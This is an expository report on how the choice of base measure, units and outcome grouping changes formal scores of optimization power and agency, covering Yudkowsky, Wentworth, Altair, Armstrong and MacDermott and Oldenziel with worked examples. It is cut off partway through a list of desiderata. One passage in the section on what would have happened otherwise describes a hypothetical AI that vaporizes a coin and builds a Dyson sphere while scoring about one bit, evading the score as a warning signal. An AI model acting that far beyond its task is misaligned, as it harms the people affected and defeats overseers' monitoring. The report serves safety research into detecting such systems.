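# How the choice of base measure shapes formal measures of agency and power

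## Base measures, units and the grouping of outcomes

Measures of agency and power are formulas that put a number on how strongly a system steers its surroundings, how much it could bring about, or how well a goal accounts for its behavior. AI safety researchers are interested in them because a reliable score might flag a system that pushes the world hard toward unusual states, even if nobody understands how the system works inside. The formulas differ a good deal in their details, but they all need a background to compare with what the system did or could do.

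Suppose a thermostat holds a room at 20 °C. In a Norwegian winter, an unheated room would almost never be at 20 °C, so the thermostat makes a large difference. On a mild day in June, the room might be at 20 °C even with the thermostat unplugged. A sensible score should be high in the first case and close to zero in the second, although the temperature is the same in both. The score therefore depends on a weighting of the temperatures that might have occurred, as well as on the temperature that did.

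Such a weighting is called a base measure. In the thermostat's case, it can naturally be interpreted as what would happen if the thermostat did nothing, and a base measure with that interpretation is called a default distribution. Many base measures have no such interpretation, because someone has simply given every possibility on a list equal weight.

### Outcomes, weights and bits

An outcome space is the set of possibilities someone has decided to tell apart, such as the six faces of a die or a range of temperatures for a room. An event is a collection of outcomes, such as "the die lands even". A base measure gives every event a nonnegative weight, and the weight of non-overlapping events taken together is the sum of their individual weights. If the whole space has weight 1, the base measure is a probability distribution.

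The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that the standard axioms of probability do not specify which weights to start from, and that length, area and volume, suitably scaled, satisfy them just as well as the chances of a die do. Lopez-Wild, in *Testing for Priors*, similarly notes that coherence requires a person's degrees of belief to fit some probability measure but does not determine which one. Whether symmetry or physics can narrow the choice is a separate dispute.

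Scores are usually logarithmic. An event with weight p counts for −log₂ p bits, so an event of weight 1/8 counts for 3 bits, and each halving of the weight adds one more. Natural logarithms give nats instead, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Changing the unit only rescales every score by the same factor, but a score has no clear meaning without the base measure that assigns the weights. Lesne (2011), in *Shannon entropy*, regrets the habit of writing the information in an outcome x as I(x), which leaves out the distribution it depends on.

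For a continuous quantity such as temperature, any single exact value normally has weight zero, so one works with densities. Verdú (2024), in *Relative information spectra with applications to statistical inference*, defines a density as a derivative dP/dQ of one measure with respect to another, which is roughly the amount of P-weight per unit of Q-weight near a given point. Every density is therefore relative to a second measure. When a textbook shows a density curve p(x) without specifying that measure, it is ordinary length along the x-axis.

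Two operations, reparameterization and coarse-graining, cause most of the problems. Reparameterization describes the same possibilities in different coordinates, such as volume instead of length. Coarse-graining groups many detailed states into one outcome.

### The cube factory

A factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot. How likely is a cube to have a side of at most half a foot? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adapting an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, gives three answers. If every length is equally likely, the answer is 1/2. The same cubes are those with a face of at most 1/4 square foot, so if every area is equally likely, the answer is 1/4. If every volume is equally likely, the answer is 1/8.

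Suppose someone wants small cubes and gets one with a side of 0.1. We measure how impressive that is by the weight of all cubes at least that small. For the same cube and the same preference, the weight is 0.1 (3.32 bits) if length is uniform, but 0.001 (9.97 bits) if volume is uniform, because a cube with a side of 0.1 has a volume of 0.001.

The pattern is general. Let s be the side, and let its k-th power be uniform between 0 and 1, for some positive k. Then s is at most t exactly when s^k is at most t^k, which has weight t^k. The score is

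−log₂(t^k) = k × (−log₂ t),

so uniformity in the k-th power multiplies the bits by k. Nothing confines k to 1, 2 and 3. With k = 30 the small cube scores almost 100 bits, and with k = 0.1 it scores a third of a bit.

Comparisons between systems are also unreliable, because the scores do not all change by the same factor. Suppose a second person wants large cubes and gets one with a side of 0.95.

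| Uniform in | Bits for a side of at most 0.1 | Bits for a side of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| length | 3.32 | 4.32 |
| area | 6.64 | 3.36 |
| volume | 9.97 | 2.81 |

With length uniform, the second person hit the smaller target. With area or volume uniform, the first person did, and by a wide margin.

Switching from length to volume does not change the score by itself. When the measure that is uniform in length is rewritten in terms of volume v, its density becomes 1/(3v^(2/3)), which is highest near zero, but the weight of "volume at most 0.001" is still 0.1. The score changes only when someone who has switched to volume then spreads the weight evenly over volume, because "uniform" means a different measure in each coordinate system. As Lesne notes, a change of coordinates preserves p(x)dx, the weight of a small interval, but not p(x), the height of the curve.

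### Merging outcomes

The same effect occurs with discrete outcomes. Suppose there are eight outcomes, ranked from best to worst and weighted equally. A system that achieves the second best is in the top 2/8 and scores 2 bits. If the six worst are merged into one, as in race results that list only first place, second place and "also ran", three outcomes remain. With equal weights on those three, the second best is in the top 2/3, and the score falls to 0.58 bits.

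Other groupings raise the score. Splitting the worst outcome into a hundred varieties of failure puts the second best in the top 2/107, for 5.74 bits. Merging the best two outcomes into one called "success" leaves seven outcomes and puts success in the top 1/7, for 2.81 bits. The probability theorist Terrence Fine, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, used this dependence on grouping to object to equal weighting as an expression of ignorance. He argued that someone truly ignorant about a list of alternatives is equally ignorant about their combinations and subdivisions, yet equal weights on each of these lists yield different probabilities.

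As with the cubes, the problem comes from applying a uniform measure again after the outcomes are redescribed. If the merged "also ran" outcome inherits the weight of its six members, it has weight 6/8, and second place is still worth 2 bits. Grouping still matters when weights are inherited, however. If the second and third best outcomes are merged, the system's result lies in the top 3/8 and is worth 1.42 bits, because the coarser description no longer distinguishes second best from third best.

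### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Information theory has a standard number for how spread out a distribution is. The entropy of a discrete distribution is the average number of bits per outcome, H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), which comes to 3 bits for eight equal outcomes. For a density one replaces the sum with an integral:

h = −∫ p(x) log₂ p(x) dx.

Unlike the entropy of discrete outcomes, the entropy of a continuous variable depends on the unit of measurement. If a cube's side length is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 foot, the density is 1 and the entropy is 0 bits. In inches, the length ranges from 0 to 12, so the density is 1/12 and the entropy is 3.58 bits. In meters, the entropy is −1.71 bits. The entropy changes because density is probability per unit of length, but the formula takes its logarithm as if it were a pure number. Claude Shannon acknowledged this dependence.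 Ellerman (2020), in *Extending Shannon entropy to continuous variables*, quotes his remark that the continuous measurement is "relative to the coordinate system".

A change of units shifts every entropy by the same amount, but a nonlinear change of coordinates can shift different entropies by different amounts. Suppose two factories make cubes with sides between 0 and 1, one uniformly distributed in length and the other in volume. Calculated in length, their entropies are 0 and −0.62 bits, so the first factory looks more varied. Calculated in volume, they are −1.30 and 0 bits, so the second looks more varied. Which factory is more varied in this sense depends on the choice of coordinate, and that choice implicitly sets the base measure.

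KL divergence brings the second measure into the open. For distributions P and Q on the same outcomes it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)],

with an integral in place of the sum for densities. In words: draw outcomes from P, note how many times more weight P gives each one than Q does, and average the logarithms. The result is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if P gives weight to something to which Q gives none. A default distribution that flatly rules out what then happens therefore produces an infinite score.

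KL divergence does not depend on coordinates. Stretching the axis multiplies both densities at a point by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. Verdú proves that every one-to-one relabeling preserves this ratio at each outcome, and therefore preserves the divergence. For the two factories, the divergence of the volume-uniform distribution from the length-uniform one is 0.62 bits, whether calculated in feet, inches or cubic meters. In the other direction it is 1.30 bits, since KL divergence is not symmetric.

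This invariance is useful, but it doesn't determine which base measure Q to use. Restricting a base measure to the target and rescaling it to total weight 1 gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the original is exactly −log₂ of the target's weight. The 3.32 and 9.97 bits in the cube example are both KL divergences of this kind, so both are invariant under relabeling. They differ because they come from different choices of Q.

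Mutual information is a special case in which the formula supplies its own Q. For two variables X and Y, such as an action and its result, it is

I(X;Y) = D(P_XY ‖ P_X P_Y),

the divergence of their actual joint distribution from the one they would have if each kept its own frequencies but they were independent. It measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose a switch controls a lamp without fail. If a fair coin decides the switch's position, switch and lamp share 1 bit. Cut the wire and they share none. Reconnect it, but leave the switch up 99 percent of the time, and they share only 0.08 bits. The wiring is as good as ever, so a weighting still matters here, this time a weighting of what goes in.

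### The data-processing inequality

When merged outcomes inherit their weights, the effect of grouping on KL divergence goes one way only. Let f be the map that sends each detailed outcome to its group, and let P_f and Q_f be the distributions over groups that result. Then

D(P_f‖Q_f) ≤ D(P‖Q).

Grouping outcomes cannot increase the divergence, because the detailed divergence equals the divergence computed on the groups plus the average divergence within them, which is never negative. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which also covers processing that adds noise. Verdú states it as the rule that no processing can increase the discrepancy.

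The example with eight outcomes shows the split. Let P be certain to produce the second-best outcome, and let Q be uniform, so the divergence is 3 bits. The earlier score was only 2 bits because it counted the best outcome as well as the second best. Merging the best two outcomes reduces the divergence to 2 bits, because P now puts all its weight on a group to which Q gives 2/8. The lost bit distinguished the second-best outcome from the best. Merging the six worst outcomes leaves the divergence unchanged, because P gives them zero probability. The earlier rise from 2 to 2.81 bits does not violate the inequality, since that calculation reset the weights after merging.

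Grouping states can also lower mutual information. If four equally frequent actions lead reliably to four different states, action and state share 2 bits. Sorting the states into two pairs reduces this to 1 bit, and grouping all four together reduces it to 0. Relabeling the states one-to-one leaves mutual information unchanged. The lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare derive this from the data-processing inequality, which implies that neither applying a relabeling nor undoing it can raise mutual information. Since undoing the relabeling restores the original value, applying it cannot have lowered that value.

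Coarser descriptions of outcomes can hide influence but cannot create it. Finer ones may reveal more, and there may be no natural place to stop refining them. If the range of side lengths is divided into 8 equal bins and a factory always hits the same one, its output diverges from the uniform distribution by 3 bits. With 1,024 bins, the divergence is 10 bits. If the factory is perfectly precise, the divergence grows without limit as the bins get narrower.

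### Where a base measure can enter

Weights that are even at one level of description are often uneven at another. A token takes three steps, each to the left or to the right. If all eight sequences of steps have equal weight, ending three steps to the right has weight 1/8, or 3 bits. If the four possible end points have equal weight, it is worth 2 bits. So it matters what a formula puts its base measure on, and there are five main candidates:

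- outcomes, meaning the states of the world that might result, like the temperatures and cubes above;
- actions, as when one compares a system with something that presses buttons at random;
- policies, where a policy is a complete rule for what to do in each situation;
- goals, when the question is how well placed a system would be across many things it might want;
- programs, when the possibilities are pieces of code, with shorter ones usually getting more weight.

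## Yudkowsky's optimization power: how small a target was hit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a measure that puts its weights on outcomes in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Many later proposals start from it. Under this measure, a capable system steers the world into outcomes it prefers, and it is more capable the smaller the region it hits.

The calculation needs two inputs. One is a preference ordering, which ranks the outcomes from worst to best and may contain ties. The other is a base measure, and for a finite list Yudkowsky was content to count outcomes. Take the outcome x that occurred, collect every outcome that ranks at least as high, and find what share of the total weight the collection has:

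M(x) = weight of all outcomes at least as good as x.

Optimization power is the negative logarithm of that share:

OP(x) = −log₂ M(x).

If only one random try in a million would do as well as a given result, that result scores 19.9 bits. Yudkowsky took logarithms because these fractions get extremely small. Someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

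Measuring optimization power requires a preference ordering, and an ordering chosen after the fact can make chance look like optimization. Any sequence of thirty fair coin flips scores 30 bits if the ordering ranks that sequence above all others. Yudkowsky guards against this with a test of prediction, which credits a system with preferences only if stating them, along with the system's power, shortens the total description of what happens. A coin that always lands heads fails the test because "it always lands heads" is as short as "it wants to land heads". From here on, this report takes the ordering as given.

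### Waste heat and the adding up of bits

Yudkowsky argues that optimization is compatible with the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy of a closed system cannot fall, because the score depends only on what someone cares about. In his example, a switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1 decides whether the world survives. Forcing it to 1 removes one bit of entropy from the switch, and that bit must go elsewhere, for example to a photon that flies off into space. Suppose the photon can be in any of 1,000 states. There are then 2,000 combinations of switch and photon, and the 1,000 with the switch at 1 all tie for best, so the score is 1 bit whichever state the photon is in. If people cared about every photon as much as about the switch, he argues, the second law would rule optimization out.

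Ignoring the waste heat helps less when the desired result is itself thermodynamic. Suppose someone wants a gram of water at 0 °C to freeze, and the base measure gives equal weight to every microstate (every exact arrangement and motion of the molecules) open to the water, liquid or solid. The water loses about 1.22 joules per kelvin of entropy when it freezes, so the frozen microstates are a fraction of about 2 to the power −1.3 × 10²³ of the total, and freezing the gram scores about 1.3 × 10²³ bits. Choosing every bit of a ten-million-bit file scores only 10⁷ bits. Under a uniform measure on microstates, an ice tray therefore scores far higher than any author, as does anything else that cools or sorts matter in bulk. With a default distribution, freezing the water on a January night in Norway scores close to zero, because it would have frozen anyway.

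Scores add across parts of the world that are independent under the base measure. If a system lands in the best quarter of outcomes in one part (2 bits) and the best eighth in another (3 bits), it has hit 1/32 of the joint space, for 5 bits. Three coins glued together facing the same way are not independent. They come up all heads half the time, so that outcome is worth 1 bit, rather than the 3 bits it would be worth with separate coins.

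The score also depends on how joint outcomes are ranked. Alex Altair's draft *Introduction to optimization* (2023) ranks throws of three separate coins by the number of heads. Four of the eight throws, including heads-heads-tails itself, are at least as good as heads-heads-tails, so that throw scores 1 bit. Scoring each coin separately and adding the results gives 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 bits. The sum matches the joint score only if "at least as good" means at least as good on every coin, a condition that two of the eight throws meet.

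Additivity also means that a machine can raise its score by repeating a task. Suppose a puzzle has eight equally weighted positions, only one of them solved, and a machine always solves it. The machine scores 3 bits after one puzzle and 6 after two, although it hasn't become any better. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post raised this objection and suggested using the expected score of a single attempt instead.

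### Solutions that seem obvious

People give little credit for a solution that is obvious to any person, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would never find it. Yudkowsky explains this as a change of base measure. Human judges presume a base level of intelligence, so a solution they find without effort seems probable and counts as few bits of optimization. He thought this was why people in 2008 could say that AI had made no progress. Programs found solutions far better than random noise, but worse than those a person would find obvious.

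A commenter compared two tasks. The first is to output ten million bits in which every bit matches its neighbors. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. The second is to output ten million bits that play as a pleasant song. Many more strings qualify, so success scores less, even though this task is hard and a few lines of code solve the first. Yudkowsky replied that the first task is harder for a system that tries strings at random against a black-box test. It seems easy to people because they immediately think of a short program for it. A measure that favors the output of short programs, such as the universal prior, would also count it as easy.

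The same complaint appears in the comments on *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. Subtraction is easy, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding the inputs that make a complicated logical formula true. Yet one can choose a subtraction problem and a logic problem that a random guess is equally likely to solve. Because the measure does not include difficulty, a pocket calculator would then score the same as a machine that could solve such logic problems efficiently, even though that machine would transform computer science.

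The formula also doesn't separate cleverness from resources. Armstrong pointed out that an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant. He didn't consider this a flaw, because he wanted to measure how powerful a system is in its actual position, with the hardware, time and money it has.

### What survives a change of base measure

If two people agree on the ordering of outcomes but use different base measures, their scores will still rank any two single outcomes the same way, provided both measures have full support. This means that each measure gives some weight to every outcome (or, for a continuous quantity, to every interval). If outcome y is better than outcome x, then everything at least as good as y is also at least as good as x, but x itself belongs only to the second set. M(y) is therefore smaller than M(x), and y scores higher. Altair proves the result in much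 the same way. The reversal in the cube factory required two people with opposite tastes.

The sizes of the scores are less robust to a change of measure. If no outcome's weight differs by more than a factor of c between the two measures, the same is true of any set of outcomes, including the one that defines M(x), so the two scores differ by at most log₂ c. A factor of 2 can shift a score by up to 1 bit and a factor of 1,000 by up to about 10 bits, which hardly matters for a score of thousands of bits.

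However, c applies to whole outcomes, and small disagreements about the parts multiply. Take strings of ten million bits again, with all ones as the single best string. If each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the best string scores 10,000,000 bits. If each bit has a 55 percent chance of being 1, it scores about 8,625,000 bits, over a million fewer.

Without a bound on the disagreement, any outcome between the worst and the best can be given any positive score. Suppose M(x), the share of outcomes at least as good as x, falls smoothly from 1 at the worst outcome to 0 at the best. As in the cube factory, switching to another full-support measure can raise this share to any positive power k, which multiplies every score by k.

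Changing the base measure can do more than multiply the score. Any smooth curve that rises from zero at the worst outcome towards infinity at the best is the score under some base measure. So for single outcomes under a fixed ordering, the base measure determines everything in the score beyond the ranking.

### Risky actions

Actions often have uncertain results. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Oldenziel, 2023) scores an action by the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities under that action. With this definition, even the ranking of actions depends on the base measure. For example, if the possible outcomes are bad, middle and good, the base measure can determine whether a sure middle outcome ranks above an even gamble between bad and good.

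| Base weights of bad, middle, good | Bad | Middle | Good | Even gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0.58 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 2.32 | 3.32 | 1.66 |

The gamble scores higher than the sure middle when the weights are equal, but lower when the default is mostly bad. Let g be the weight of good, and w the combined weight of middle and good. The gamble scores −½ log₂ g and the sure middle scores −log₂ w, so the gamble scores higher exactly when w² > g. This holds in the first row, where w² = 4/9 and g = 1/3, but not in the second, where w² = 0.04 and g = 0.1.

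An ordering alone can't settle comparisons of this kind. In the discussion under MacDermott and Oldenziel's post, Altair imagines five outcomes ranked from A, the worst, to E, the best. One option gives a 30 percent chance of B and a 70 percent chance of D, and the other gives a 40 percent chance of A and a 60 percent chance of E. To choose between them, one needs numbers for how much better each outcome is than the one below it. Averaging bits takes these numbers from the base measure, but there's no reason rare outcomes should be better by exactly those amounts.

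An action's expected score is a sum over the levels of the preference ordering. Each level contributes the bits gained by moving up to it from the level below, times the action's probability of producing an outcome at least that good. Every full-support measure assigns a positive number of bits to each level above the lowest, and the choice of measure can make those numbers arbitrarily large or small. So if one action is at least as likely as another to reach each level, it scores at least as high under every measure. If each action is likelier than the other to reach some level, some measures favor the first action and others favor the second. The gamble is likelier to reach good (1/2 against 0), while the sure thing is likelier to reach at least middle (1 against 1/2), so which one scores higher depends on the measure.

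In 2012, Armstrong considered two other ways of scoring gambles. The first averages the scores and adds a bonus for uncertainty, because optimization power resembles an entropy and entropy grows with uncertainty. Take eight equally weighted states and an even chance of the best (3 bits) or the fourth best (1 bit). The average is 2 bits and the bonus is 1, so the gamble scores 3 bits, the same as getting the best state for certain, even though the gamble is worse. The second treats every gamble on the eight states as an outcome in its own right and spreads the weight evenly over all of them. Getting the best state for certain is then a single point among infinitely many gambles, so it has weight zero and its score rises from 3 bits to infinity.

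### What would have happened otherwise

Armstrong asked what "a million random tries" means. It could mean randomizing the outcome, randomizing the system's actions, removing the system, or replacing it with something simpler. To see how much the choice matters, suppose a robot drops a parcel into the correct one of 16 bins. The probabilities for the alternatives are invented but plausible.

| What happens instead | Chance of the right bin | Robot's score in bits |
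|---|---|---|
| The parcel lands in a random bin | 1/16 | 4 |
| The robot gets ten random left-or-right commands, and only one sequence works | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| There is no robot, and staff sort by hand | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| The robot is switched off and blocks the belt | 1/1,000 | 9.97 |
| An older machine sorts the parcel | 1/2 | 1 |

If the baseline is an outcome chosen uniformly at random, the score depends on how many outcomes are counted as possible. Armstrong, crediting the commenter Tim Tyler, imagines a system whose goal is to print the smallest non-negative integer, and which prints 0. It scores 33.2 bits if the printer allows ten digits and 66.4 bits for printing the same 0 if the printer allows twenty.

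Short lists are more worrying. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* describes an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads on its next flip. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere (a shell of collectors around a star) to power its search for any sign that it was tricked. The coin already had a one-half chance of not landing heads, so the AI scores only about 1 bit, and anyone using the score as a warning signal would miss the Dyson sphere.

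Using random actions as the baseline separates skill from physical strength. A commenter on Altair's earlier post, *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012), proposed replacing a system's output with noise. The output of an AI that affects the world only through a one-gigabit connection would be compared with all 2^(10⁹) signals it could send in a second, each given equal weight. Paralysis wouldn't count against a person's intelligence, because no signal from the brain could move the paralyzed limb. Altair objected that forest fires and natural selection have no clear list of outputs, that weighting outputs equally needs a justification, and that random output is a strange status quo because it is often destructive. For example, a car with random controls lurches about and hits things, while a car that does nothing stays still.

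It is hard to specify what taking the system away means. Altair wondered whether the matter that makes up the system should disappear or stay in place without acting, what would count as a null action, and whether the system should never have existed. In the parcel example, removing the robot and switching it off give scores almost 10 bits apart. Armstrong also noticed that a complete description of a final state includes whether the system is in it, so no world with the system is strictly the same as a world without it. To say that the system achieved one of the states that might have occurred anyway, one has to coarse-grain the descriptions until the two kinds of world match.

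A simpler system is the easiest replacement to try, since the older sorting machine may still be available. It amounts to Yudkowsky's base level of intelligence, with an actual machine in place of a vague human standard. But the score then measures improvement over that machine, so the same new robot would get fewer bits in a factory with a better old machine.

### Forgetting the agent and keeping everything else

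The AI safety researcher Abram Demski raised a more basic difficulty in 2023. Yudkowsky had described being driven to the airport by a friend in a city he didn't know. He couldn't predict any of her turns, but he could predict that they would arrive. The friend's score depends on how likely she would be to get there by turning at random. Suppose there are ten intersections with three ways out of each, and only one route gets there in time. Random turning succeeds once in 59,049 tries, so the friend scores 15.8 bits.

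Demski objects that the passenger doesn't believe the driver turns at random. If the passenger is 95 percent sure of arriving on time, the arrival scores only 0.07 bits under those beliefs. To get 15.8 bits, the passenger has to forget that the driver knows the way and wants to reach the airport, while remembering the streets, the traffic and the time of the flight. People can often do this, but Demski doubts that there is a general recipe. Any procedure for selectively forgetting an agent would first have to identify the agent, so it would need to include an agent detector. The score can therefore only serve as a check on an agent that someone has already located.

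One reply was that such forgetting is ordinary. To judge a friend's competence, people imagine a typical person in the same situation and compare the two. Demski agreed that people do this, but still doubted that any satisfying mathematical version could do without the detector. The method works for friends because there are many typical people to compare them with. It is less useful for a new kind of AI system, or for a process spread over thousands of machines that nobody has yet recognized as a single agent.

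### A fact about the observer or about the world

If the score measures surprise, it seems to depend on what the observer knows. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker objected that learning how a system works should not make its results less optimized. Someone who writes an optimization algorithm and knows where it will end up isn't surprised by the result, but the algorithm is still optimizing.

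Altair replied that Baker had the wrong surprise in mind. The score is how surprised someone would be on the hypothesis that no optimizer is present. One can be certain that there is an optimizer and still work out how strange the result would be without one. (Whether a strange result is good evidence for an optimizer also depends on how likely the result would be with one.)

Baker wasn't satisfied and compared the approach to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "there is an atom here" predicts what one sees. Altair answered that the score measures the amount of optimization, much as length measures an object's size, but doesn't define optimization. Altair defines optimization as the movement of a system's state up an ordering.

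I think Altair's reply meets the objection about the programmer, but the default distribution still depends on the observer. Another commenter made this complaint using the example of getting a taco, which is harder in a desert than in Berkeley. A sensible default should make getting one less likely in the desert, but working out how much less likely is most of what the measure was supposed to do.

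Altair accepts this for the draft's example, a rocket that carries samples from another planet back to Earth. One could spread the weight evenly over the whole region of space that contains both planets, over all outcomes that release the energy in the fuel, or over the orbits with that energy that pass through the launch site. Altair sees no single objective choice among them and adds that the more one assumes about the system, the less surprising its success becomes.

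Learning more can also raise the score. A reply under MacDermott and Oldenziel's post gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. Its builder gives the room a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, so a tidy room scores 11 bits. If the builder becomes surer that the room would have stayed messy, the score rises. A later comment in the same discussion suggests avoiding imagined worlds by messing up the room the same way twice and recording what happens, first with the robot and then without it.

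The experiment lets other people check the default, once they agree on what counts as the same mess. But if the room is fully deterministic, every run without the robot ends in a mess, so the default chance of tidiness is zero and the score is infinite. The finite 11 bits came from the builder's uncertainty, or from small differences between runs that the description "the same mess" leaves out. The experiment also can't be run for an AI system that has already changed a whole economy, because there is no second economy in which to leave the system switched off.

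## Measures built on utility functions, and a 2023 impossibility result

A preference ordering ranks outcomes without recording how much better one is than the next, so optimization power can be very large even when the outcome has barely improved. Armstrong imagined an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human solution but only slightly better, and thought such an AI was nothing to fear. One reply was that the small gain reflects the problem rather than the AI. If half of all possible plans succeed at least 99 percent of the time, one bit of optimization is enough to find one of them, and a hundred more bits can raise the chance of success by at most one percentage point.

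Altair noticed in 2012 that the score also doesn't reflect how much better a system could have done. Two systems may both land in the top thousandth of outcomes, but the outcomes above that point may be barely better for one and vastly better for the other. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that with only an ordering, one can pick out a particular moment, such as the median one, but cannot add up performance over time.

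A utility function assigns each outcome x a number u(x), and an agent with that function prefers whichever gamble has the higher average utility, called expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility. Their theorem doesn't fix the zero or the unit of the utility scale, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit use different zeros and units to measure temperature. Utilities of 0, 3 and 4 describe the same preferences as 10, 40 and 50, because in both cases the middle outcome lies three quarters of the way from worst to best. A score built on utility should therefore be the same for both.

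### Wentworth's equivalence

John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) treats optimization as reducing the number of bits needed to describe the world. An efficient code uses short strings for likely messages, and if a model assigns outcome x probability q(x), the best code for that model uses about −log₂ q(x) bits for x. If a model assigns high probability to there being a house on a certain plot, its code has short strings for states with a house and long ones for states with piles of lumber, so a builder who turns the lumber into a house shortens the description.

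Any utility function on a finite list of outcomes can be turned into such a model:

q(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of 2^u(y) over all outcomes y.

This is the softmax distribution. The code length of x is log₂ Z − u(x), so if an action leads to outcomes with distribution P,

average code length = log₂ Z − E_P[u],

where E_P[u] is the expected utility under P. Since Z is the same for every action, the action with the shortest average description is the one with the highest expected utility. With utilities 0, 1 and 2, for example, the model's probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and the code lengths are 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits. Each unit of utility saves one bit. A comment under the post notes that the neuroscientist Karl Friston writes preferences as a probability distribution in the same way.

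Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, objected that utility may have no upper limit, whereas code lengths can't fall below zero. Wentworth proposed imposing a limit and then raising it. If each paperclip is worth one unit of utility and there can be at most 1,000, ten paperclips take about 991 bits to describe and eleven take about 990. Raising the limit makes both descriptions longer, but eleven paperclips still take one bit fewer than ten, and only these differences are meaningful.

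Wentworth also splits the average code length into two parts:

average code length = H(P) + D(P‖q).

If the agent can't change the entropy H(P), maximizing utility is equivalent to making the world resemble the model q. An agent that can change the entropy will often do something else. In the example with three outcomes, matching q exactly gives an expected description length of 1.38 bits, all entropy. Producing the best outcome for certain gives only 0.81 bits, all divergence from q, so a utility maximizer does that instead. Wentworth restores the equivalence by adding random variables to the description until the total entropy is the same whatever the agent does.

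### The counting measure inside the softmax

The softmax formula gives every outcome the same starting weight and then multiplies it by 2^u(x), so it assumes a counting measure. Suppose someone splits the worst of the three outcomes into a hundred varieties of failure, each with utility 0. The code length of the best outcome rises from 0.81 to 4.73 bits. The gaps between code lengths still match the gaps in utility, so the ranking of actions stays the same. But the probability of failure in the model that the agent is supposed to imitate rises from 1/7 to 100/106.

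For continuous outcomes there is a further complication. An exact real number takes infinitely many bits, so one encodes it to some small precision dx and, as Wentworth explains in the comments, sets aside the −log dx bits that every value needs. Those bits are the same for every value only in the coordinate one started with. Return to the cubes, with side s between 0 and 1, and let the density over s be 2^u(s)/Z. The same distribution has a different density over the volume v = s³:

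log₂(density over v) = u(s) − log₂ Z − log₂(3s²).

The last term comes from the Jacobian, 3s², which is the rate at which volume changes with side length. Reading utilities off the density over volume therefore gives small cubes extra utility that was not in the original function. Suppose a customer likes large cubes and has u(s) = 4s. Cubes with sides of 0.9 and 0.1 have utilities of 3.6 and 0.4. The extra term changes these to 2.32 and 5.46, so the smaller cube ranks higher. Reapplying the softmax directly over volume restores the ranking, but it defines a different target distribution.

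### Bits that are only rescaled utility

MacDermott and Oldenziel accept the equivalence but deny that it provides a measure of optimization in bits. The number of bits one action saves over another equals its extra expected utility, so it depends on an arbitrary choice of utility unit. Doubling the three utilities to 0, 2 and 4 changes no preference, but the code lengths become 4.39, 2.39 and 0.39 bits, and each step saves two bits instead of one.

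An exchange under Wentworth's post illustrates the difference from optimization power. A commenter imagined a person who hates a quarter of 2^100 possible states and likes the rest. Confining the world to the liked states removes only 0.42 bits of possibilities, however terrible the hated states are. Wentworth thought this was right, since such a person is easy to satisfy. But 0.42 bits is the ordering-based score with a uniform base measure. In the softmax code, moving from a hated state to a liked one can save 1 bit or 1,000 bits, depending on the unit of utility.

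MacDermott and Oldenziel tried to repair optimization power instead, by weighting each outcome by its utility. Let w be the worst outcome and p the default distribution. Their score for x is

−log₂ [ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) over outcomes y at least as good as x, divided by the same sum over all y ].

Rescaling or shifting utility doesn't change this measure. With utilities 0, 3 and 4 and equal default probabilities, the best outcome scores −log₂(4/7) = 0.81 bits, compared with 1.58 bits under the ordering-based score. The second best scores 0, because the worst outcome adds nothing to either sum. The measure was meant to give the second best of three outcomes a higher score when it is almost as good as the best, but that outcome scores 0 whatever its utility.

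The formula also depends on outcomes that can't happen. Adding a fourth outcome with utility −1,000 and default probability zero changes the scores of the two top outcomes to 1.58 and 0.58 bits. MacDermott and Oldenziel wrote that such an addition makes the score arbitrarily low, but under their formula it moves the score toward the ordering-based one. They are still right that the formula is brittle, because how much the utilities matter depends on an impossible outcome.

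### Altair's rate of change

Altair had approached the problem through time. Let V(t) be the expected utility of the future as it stands at time t. Altair wanted the score to be positive when V rises and negative when it falls, and wanted constant optimization power to produce exponential growth in V, because good optimizers use their gains to improve themselves. The rate of change dV/dt fails the second requirement. Dividing it by V satisfies that one but gives the wrong sign when V is negative, so Altair tentatively settled on

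(dV/dt) / |V|.

If V is 100 and rising by 10 a year, the score is 0.1 per year. Adding 900 to every utility changes no preference but cuts the score to 0.01, and the score grows without bound as V approaches zero. Altair wondered whether utility might have a natural zero after all, at the point where an optimizer has no resources and can't do anything. There is no obvious reason for zero resources to mean zero utility, since resources determine what an agent can do, while utility describes how good the results are. One commenter preferred plain dV/dt and saw no need for the second requirement, since exponential growth in utility could come from growing optimization power.

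### Six desiderata and what they allow

In *Optimisation Measures* (2023), MacDermott and Oldenziel turned their wishes into formal conditions. The score depends on the default distribution p, the distribution p_a that action a produces, and the utility function u. They wanted:

1. Continuity: small changes in p, p_a or u produce small changes in the score.
2. Invariance under positive scaling: multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing.
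3. Invariance under translation: adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility: an action that does only as well as the default scores 0.
5. Strict monotonicity: an action with higher expected utility scores higher.
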